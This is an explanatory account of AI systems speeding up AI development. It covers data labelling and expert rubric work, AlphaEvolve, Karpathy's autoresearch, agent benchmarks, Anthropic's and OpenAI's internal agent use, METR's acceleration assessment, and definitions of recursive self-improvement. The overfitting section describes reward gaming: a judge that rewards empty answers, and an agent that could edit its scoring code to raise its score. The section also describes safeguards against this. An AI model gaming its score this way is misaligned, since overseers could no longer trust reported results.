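Sama disputed much of this. It said the target was 70 passages a shift, workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour, and they could see licensed therapists individually at any time. It also said the $12.50 covered its other costs. OpenAI confirmed that the workers had contributed to the detector, but said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI had understood that workers could refuse tasks and that there were limits on how much explicit material they saw.

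Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked it to collect images, some of them illegal, for a separate project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects, and the others lost their jobs.

Nineteen of InstructGPT's contractors answered a voluntary survey, and about 90% of them agreed that their pay was fair. Contractors with complaints may have been less likely to reply.

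AI feedback can spare people some of this reading, but Anthropic's method still relied on tens of thousands of prompts from crowdworkers who had tried to make a model say something harmful.

### What people still do

DeepSeek's human annotators no longer rated most answers, but they still decided how good reasoning should be written. They rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model used these examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. For tasks without a reliable automatic check, such as writing, DeepSeek also used human annotation to create training examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

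Other developers pay professionals to write standards for such tasks. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) explains that no objective test shows whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on detailed criteria written by experts. The article follows a writer who lost her marketing work to AI and then found a job through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. She joined several hundred people who wrote sample requests, ideal answers, and long checklists of what made each answer ideal. One task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

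These checklists resemble Anthropic's 16 principles, but each applies to a single request. A judge deciding whether an analysis mentions a particular risk has less room for its own preferences than one deciding which analysis is better.

Doctors and lawyers also write cases difficult enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answer, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on pay from Dagens PS. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. The average for all AI trainers is about $31, and some workers report as little as three euros.

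Even well-paid work can be insecure. Mercor cancelled the writer's first project within days, without warning. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. After that, she and her colleagues were not paid for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at the same time, so more people competed for the same tasks.

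The supply of problems that only experts can solve is also shrinking. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, told reporters that he writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, and the latest version of ChatGPT then solves them in half an hour.

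## AlphaEvolve and autoresearch, where language models rewrite training code

By 2025, models rated most answers in some training runs, but people still wrote most of the training code. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and a scoring function selects the better versions. One result cut the training time of Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve, by 1%. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training script of a small language model. In two days, it ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%.

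### The loop in AlphaEvolve

The user supplies a working program and a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. The first version can be crude. Comments in the code mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and everything else stays fixed. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that then runs without people:

1. The system draws a program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few others as inspiration.
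2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the user has added, such as equations or a research paper.
3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit gives a passage of code to find and the code that should replace it.
4. The system applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it with the user's function.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, and the loop starts again.

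In the paper's example, the program trains an image classifier. The prompt shows a network with three residual blocks that reached 86.2% accuracy, and an older one with plain convolutions that reached 79.6%. The language model proposes using six blocks instead of three, and replacing Adam with AdamW with a weight decay of 0.0001. A person tuning the network by hand might well have tried the same changes.

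AlphaEvolve used two versions of Gemini 2.0, a faster one that wrote most of the proposals and a stronger one that wrote fewer but better ones. Users can save compute by setting easy tests that a program must pass before the more compute-intensive ones. The database keeps a variety of good programs because a search that only edits the current best can get stuck.

Evolutionary search also produced AmoebaNet and Primer, but it made changes at random. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so more of its changes make sense. People also don't have to list the operations it may use, as they did for the controller in architecture search. Better models help too. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, used small language models and needed millions of proposals to improve functions of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands to improve files of several hundred lines.

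AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result came from rewriting a training program. Novikov and colleagues wanted a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices with fewer multiplications, and started from a standard program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. Over 15 rounds of edits, the language models changed the optimiser and the starting values, added random noise, and added a term to the loss that favoured multiples of one half. The rewritten program found a method for complex numbers that uses 48 multiplications, down from 49 in the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

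### What Google gained

Google's data centres have to assign each computing job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while half of its processors are idle, nobody can use those processors. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 GB. A machine with 8 processors and 16 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and a score of −3. A machine with 5 processors and 80 GB free has c = 0.8, m = 0.1 and a score of about −9. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher. Placing it on the second would leave 72 GB of memory free but only one processor to use it.

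The engineers developed the formula in a simulator using past workloads, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the formula had already been running for more than a year.

AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training by improving a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. Tiles that are too large don't fit into the chip's fast memory, and tiles that are too small make the chip spend too long moving data. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, so engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rules using half of the shapes that Google's teams needed, and the other half were kept for testing.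 The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

The second number is so much smaller because training involves many other operations. If the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, it needs 1/1.23 = 81.3% of its old time, a saving of 18.7%. For the whole run,

time saved = kernel's share of training time × 18.7%

A total saving of 1% therefore implies that the kernel took up about 5.3% of training time. In a run of 100 days, it would have taken 5.3 days before the change and 4.3 days after. Even cutting the kernel's time to zero would have saved only 5.3 days, so large overall gains need improvements in many parts of the code.

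The saving in engineers' time was larger. Engineers had needed several months to tune such a kernel according to the paper, or weeks according to the announcement, while AlphaEvolve took days. In *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta reports that its own system produced kernels 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads and cut development time from weeks to hours.

By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its TPU chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. The size of such a gain probably depends on how heavily the original code was already tuned, and Google's kernels had already been tuned a lot.

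### Karpathy's autoresearch

In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) describes a setup with three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent must not change it. The second, train.py, contains the network, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains plain English instructions that a person writes and revises. The agent edits train.py, trains for exactly five minutes on one graphics card, and keeps the edit if the validation score improves. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

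The score is bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it has not trained on:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ p) / number of bytes

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. If a four-letter word is one token and the model assigns it a probability of 1/16, the word adds 4 bits to the total, or 1 bit per byte. If the word is instead two tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 1/4, it still adds 4 bits. The agent can therefore change the model's vocabulary size without distorting the comparison.

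Karpathy judged the changes by a different measure, the time his nanochat software needs to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. The early figures come from nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard*, and the later ones from Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, and from Karpathy's comments on the forum Hacker News:

| Version | Training time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's original, 2019 | 168 hours |
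| nanochat, January 29, 2026 | 3.04 hours |
| nanochat before autoresearch | 2.02 hours |
| After the first round | 1.80 hours |
| After the second round | 1.65 hours |

Together, the two rounds saved 18%. The 20 or so changes in the first round saved an average of about 0.6% each, and roughly 34 of every 35 experiments led to nothing.

Most of the first changes corrected things that Karpathy had overlooked. He had rescaled the queries and keys in the attention layers but left out a multiplier, so attention was spread too evenly over the words. In a softmax, scores of 1 and 0 give shares of 73% and 27%, and multiplying the scores by 2 raises the larger share to 88%. The agent also found that one group of weights had no regularisation (a penalty or other limit against overfitting), and it improved AdamW's settings and the schedule for weight decay.

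For the second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another project, a contest to train GPT-2 quickly. This time the agent also added new parts to the network. One, the "smear gate", lets each token take in some information from the token before it. Another, the "backout" connection, subtracts part of an earlier layer's output before the final prediction.

Kahn points out in "The Karpathy Loop" (*Fortune*, 2026) that the agent was not improving itself, since the model being trained was much smaller and simpler than the model editing the training code.

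### Agents against ordinary search programs

Critics said Karpathy had reinvented automated tuning. He replied that earlier architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code and learn from previous experiments. On Hacker News, one reader accepted this in theory but argued that Bayesian optimisation would have found most of the actual changes much faster.

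Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested this on Karpathy's own task. They gave nine methods 24 hours of training time each and repeated every search three times. Some methods could only change 14 settings, which a program had extracted from the script and for which people had set the ranges. Others could rewrite the script. All of them started from about 0.991 bits per byte, and the table shows the average best score with the spread between repeats:

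| Method | Could change | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code in the script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES, a form of evolution | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any code in the script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
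| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the best classical method, TPE, beat the agents, but its result looks more like a tie with the Opus agent. TPE led by only 0.0002, about a tenth of the spread between its own repeats. The agent needed a large language model to come that close.

The Qwen agent did worse than random search when it could only choose settings, because it hardly moved away from the starting values. Two other methods using the same model ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, even though the model could see which earlier trials had failed. The rate was 11% for TPE, a statistical program that keeps track of such failures more reliably.

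Centaur combined the two approaches. CMA-ES proposed every trial, but in 30% of them a language model was given the proposal along with CMA-ES's current estimates, and could override the proposal. In one trial, the model changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits graphics cards better, and switched to a form of attention that needs less memory. CMA-ES has no information about hardware or attention, so it could have found these changes only by trial and error. When Qwen made 80% of the proposals, the score worsened to 0.9902.

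The critics were therefore largely right about ordinary tuning. The study is weaker evidence about new architectures, because its agents could not look up papers or other people's code, whereas Karpathy's agent did so in the second round.

Several agents may also do better than one. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three teams of agents worked separately on the architecture, the optimiser and the training schedule. They reached 0.978 bits per byte after 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. In another comparison, the single agent ran 100 experiments and found no improvement.

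### Repeating the records of the NanoGPT speedrun

The contest that Karpathy's agent consulted is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small GPT-2 to a fixed validation loss on eight graphics cards. Between June 2024 and May 2025 they cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Every record came with its code, so researchers could test whether an agent can make the same improvements.

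Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the records into 19 tasks. In each one, the agent received the code of one record and tried to match the speed of the next. The score was the share of the human improvement that it recovered:

share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time)

If people cut the training time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cut it to 9.2, the agent recovered 0.8/2 = 40% of the improvement. Some agents also received hints, which ranged from an outline of the new code to a short paper about it.

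Without hints, none of the agents recovered more than 20% on average. With all the hints, the best one, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered about 46%. When Zhao and colleagues added documentation to the prompt for one record that used new software, the agents did slightly worse.

The agents did worst when they had to build on their own work. Starting from the first human record, the best agent recovered about 60% of the next improvement. When it continued from its own code, it recovered only about 20% of the following improvement, compared with 60% when it started from the human code. By the third step it recovered nothing. This matters for any plan to let agents improve training over many rounds, because each round carries over the flaws of the last.

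These agents used models from early 2025, so their results no longer show what agents can do. A year later, Karpathy's agent took ideas from the same contest and got some of them to work in different code. Schmid reports that the company Prime Intellect ran a similar loop for 10,000 trials and beat the human baseline. Longer tasks were still difficult in mid-2026. *AutoTrainess* (2026) found that even powerful agents struggled to run the later stages of a language model's training from start to finish, and that purpose-built tools raised their scores by 3 to 8 points.

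### Overfitting to the score

An agent that tests hundreds of changes on the same validation text will keep some that were only lucky. Suppose 100 changes have no real effect, and chance moves their scores with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The best of the 100 will look about 0.00125 better than the starting point, because the largest of 100 random draws lies around 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

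Karpathy's results are fairly safe from this. The agent selected changes by a small model's bits per byte, while the times in the table come from a larger model that had to match GPT-2 on a separate set of tests. Luck with one piece of validation text would not carry over to both a larger model and different tests.

Five-minute runs carry a different risk. One reader on Hacker News pointed out that a change could speed up the first few minutes and leave the model unable to improve later. Karpathy himself writes that the agent finds the best model for one machine and one time limit. Even a model that trains in just under two hours is tiny, and gains at that size may not carry over to larger models. In an optimiser study by Wen and colleagues, speedups over AdamW shrank as models grew. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, only two of 20 newer modifications passed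 a strict statistical test at 1.2 billion parameters. But some gains do survive, such as Muon, which came out of the NanoGPT speedrun and has been adopted by developers of much larger models.

AlphaEvolve's kernel rules avoid much of this uncertainty. They change how the chip divides a calculation but not the result, so the model learns exactly as before. Engineers can measure the saving directly on the hardware they use.

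The score can also be wrong. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a task in which agents trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to chat, with a small language model as the judge. The judge sometimes preferred an answer that was empty or contained only punctuation. Training on those answers taught the model to write more of them, and it got worse with each step. Both agents in the case study had this problem.

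An agent that can edit the scoring code could raise its score without improving anything, so Schmid argues that the agent must not be able to change that code. Autoresearch keeps the scoring code in a file that the agent is instructed not to edit. Google added more checks when AlphaEvolve edited the attention code in one of its Transformers, making the main kernel 32% faster. The system compared every edited version with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs.

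Writing a good scoring function takes a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding goals and scores that led to valid solutions. They often noticed that a constraint was missing only after seeing the system's output.

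## How much development work models did at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Karpathy's agent worked on one training script for a tiny model, but by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were using agents in much of the work on their largest models. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, and OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours. In November the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. People at both companies still chose what to work on, and OpenAI's researchers said most of the main ideas behind its newest models had come from people.

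### Who writes the code at Anthropic

From 2021 to 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote code the way people at other technology companies did. Then they began asking chatbots for short pieces of code and copying these into their files. From 2025, agents edited whole files, and by 2026 agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude's share of the code rose from a few percent before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026.

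This figure covers merged lines, which are those accepted into the company's codebase. It may be too low, because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include code that ordinary programs generated. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

Engineers now mostly direct Claude and review the results. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days. The engineers who trained OPT-175B had done such work by hand.

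Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged each session, counting it as a success if the agent had clearly finished the task without needing correction. The size of the rise is uncertain because model judges sometimes favour output from their own model family, and employees may have changed the kinds of tasks they gave Claude.

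Claude also reviews every proposed code change before it is merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People review code too, but agents write it faster than people can read it, so human review has become a bottleneck.

### Fast experiments and the choice of the next step

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

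The starting code evidently had a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against expecting such gains in real training. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1% when it worked on Google's heavily tuned code. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other and with people, because they all start from the same code. On this test, Claude went from slightly below a skilled researcher's result to far above it in less than a year.

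People had set the goal of that test. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could judge what to try next, using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's actual step.

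The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, in 51% of cases, and that of Mythos Preview in 64%. With 129 moments, each figure varies by about four points by chance, so the improvement is probably real. But Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers went wrong, and the judge could see that they had gone wrong, so a score above 50% does not mean that the model has better judgment than the researchers.

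A footnote gives the result for 127 other moments, at which the researcher's next step had been a strong one. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. How the models would do overall depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they did so at one moment in four, a model with these two scores would suggest the better step in

0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 20% = 31%

of all cases. A researcher who always followed its advice would then do worse, though one who asked for a second opinion when stuck might do better.

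Agents have also run a whole project. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which they worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that they closed:

share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If their accuracies were 60% and 80%, closing a quarter of the gap would mean reaching 65%. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

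Claude may come to lead more projects like this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027. His forecast assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude has already taken on.

### Success rates at OpenAI

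OpenAI had aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026. That month, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include a minimum success rate.

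OpenAI measured success rates using an agent that read records of its researchers' sessions. The agent estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the researcher's agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an unclear outcome. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed a researcher to intervene at least once.

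OpenAI updated these figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports the results in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"):

| Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work, March 2026 | 23% |
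| Two to four hours, latest figure | 46% |
| Four to eight hours, March 2026 | 13% |
| Four to eight hours, latest figure | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Agents' success rates differ more between kinds of work than they have improved since March. Agents did best at monitoring training runs and worst at some of the programming. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents got better. The success rates understate the improvement if researchers now hand over difficult tasks they used to keep for themselves, but overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks agents can handle.

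In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used the same data to estimate the longest tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time. His estimate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for tasks that may have been unclear or impossible, and about nine minutes from similar data at Google. On METR's standard tests, Mythos Preview had reached 80% success on four-hour tasks.

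Part of this gap comes from how researchers measure human time. METR bases its times on generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the field may be up to ten times as fast. The tests also need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which are less common in real research. Naam concludes that forecasts based on such tests greatly exaggerate what agents can do. His 80% standard is strict, though, because an agent that fails at half its tasks can still save a researcher time if the failures are easy to spot.

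### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. They mostly credited people, ixbt.com reports. Researchers working on safety and post-training, the stage after pretraining, credited people with all of the main ideas, although models had helped implement them. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas.

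Other evidence supports the researchers' account, which may be biased in their own favor. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up only a tiny part, though this understates how much planning the agents did, since planning takes fewer words than code. The staff still considered themselves better than models at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher doubted that this advantage would last long.

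Anthropic gives a similar account of its own staff, but argues that ideas matter less than people think. It says breakthroughs such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, Anthropic argues, each researcher could direct far more work than before.

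Much of the history of these methods supports Anthropic's point about small steps, but someone also had to decide which steps to take. At the strong moments in Anthropic's comparison, researchers usually chose better than Claude. The company reports that it now has far more ideas and projects than it can pursue, which makes choosing among them more important. People who choose well may therefore become more valuable as the rest of the work takes less effort.

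### Why code, agent hours and self-reports are weak measures

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and reading, planning and discussion the other half, then even agents that made coding instant would let the researcher finish only twice as many projects. Eight times as much code would then mean four times as much code per project, unless agents had also sped up the other half of the work.

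Some of the extra code is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have assigned a person to it for that long, so the fixes shouldn't be counted as saving four years of research.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate what the growth in code implied for research, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All the models implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Kwa presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed. The result also depends on the assumption about quality, and many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code had been worse than human code until late 2025.

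Agent hours measure effort rather than results, so an agent that spends all night on an approach that cannot work adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in the same time. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. ixbt.com gives a later figure of 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher, up from 0.5.

The median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of computing a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, at the prices the company charges its customers. Researchers evidently found agents worth using more, but these figures don't show how much more research they got done either. OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments, but they could have done that without agents, because the company has much more computing power than it had in 2025.

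Programmers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them have been unreliable. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers list real tasks from projects they knew well, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. As IBM recounts in *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"), the programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Most had used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

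METR could not simply repeat the trial with better models. It explained in its February 2026 update that programmers had begun to hold back the tasks where AI helped most, because they might have to do them without it. One avoided submitting tasks that took 2 hours with AI and 20 without. A trial missing such tasks will underestimate the benefit of AI.

Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents said AI had made them 3 times as fast at the median, but had increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure. If a report that used to take three days now takes one, people may use the two free days for less important work.

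In March 2026, 130 research employees at Anthropic estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about 4 times, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May 2026, METR reviewed one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and found that an employee survey in it offered little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its questions' framing and lack of detail.

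OpenAI asked 101 research employees what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team, or 30% of its computing power. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, agents multiply each person's work by 10/6, or about 1.7. The choice was hypothetical, but 1.7 is far below most estimates people give when asked directly how much more productive they have become.

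### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The rate at which the models themselves improve is a better measure. Most of the necessary data is secret, but Anthropic let the nonprofit METR examine its records from August 12 to October 29, 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes what METR found. METR had test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing used in training, and staff surveys, and it conducted about 15 interviews. Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

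The main public result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index called AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, the company made about two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. AECI is Anthropic's version of an index by the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many test scores into one number.

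Based on all the evidence, METR also judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. This range is wider because it covers more than the statistical error in the scores. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR was less sure about broader ones. Most of the staff on the project accepted the estimate, but some disagreed.

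METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It thought most of the current acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in research, but called this significantly uncertain. In late 2025, other causes had probably played a large part. Staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

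The estimate could be too high because AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, which suit current training methods, and because Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make even an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. It could also be too low, since some growth rates had risen again recently and AECI has sometimes understated improvements in practical use.

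Others have read the data differently. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user replotted METR's graph and found that the data also fit a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Naam thinks much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

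Figures from OpenAI suggest a smaller change. On OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Because the two periods overlap, this ratio is smaller than a comparison of separate periods would give. Still, the figures are some reason not to assume that METR's estimate for Anthropic holds for the whole industry.

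Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material, and they did. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

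Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster too. Naam called the secrecy irresponsible and noted that OpenAI had published much more. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which counts in favour of its conclusion.

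### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Cotra's argument starts from two sources of progress, more computation for training and better methods that get more out of the same computation. Suppose each had contributed one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total means going from two units to four. If computation still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so researchers have to find improvements 3 times as fast. If methods had contributed twice as much as computation, researchers would have to find improvements 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it, Cotra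 uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

rate of finding improvements ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, finding improvements twice as fast takes 4 times as much labour, and finding them 3 times as fast takes 9 times as much (3²). Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need still more labour to keep up the new rate. Cotra finally guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive.

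This is close to the staff's own estimates. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their gain at about 12 times on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But METR collected these numbers partly from informal Slack polls, and self-reports of this kind have misled researchers before. The trade-off survey at OpenAI implied a gain of only 1.7 times. The companies and their internal models differ, but the gap is large. Either Anthropic's researchers benefit far more, or Cotra's formula requires too much labour, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

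Cotra thinks the gains could compound, because faster research produces better models, which speed up research further. She writes that, on a simple extrapolation, this would lead to superintelligence within a year. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data, and it was not confident in its latest view.

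### Competing definitions of recursive self-improvement

Whether this work counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Anthropic uses the term only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company says it has not reached this point and may never reach it. It considers a less extreme future likely, in which AI does most of the development and the gains compound, but people still set the research directions and judge the results.

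OpenAI uses "recursive self-improvement" more broadly, for AI that helps speed up the development of its own next generations. It calls the end point "full" recursive self-improvement and wants companies to be required to report publicly on their progress towards it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but even that system would fall short of Anthropic's definition because it would work under human supervision.

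If any kind of help counts, models have helped improve their successors for years. Llama 3 graded the web pages in FineWeb-Edu, DeepSeek-V3 compared answers to train R1, and AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, shortened Gemini's training. In each case, people decided how to use the results. By this broad definition, the process began well before 2026, and the open question is how fast it is going.

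Anthropic's safety policy also includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra describes it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. A company could meet both conditions while people still chose every research direction. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it might meet the threshold imminently, while Cotra thinks it already has. The nonprofit METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
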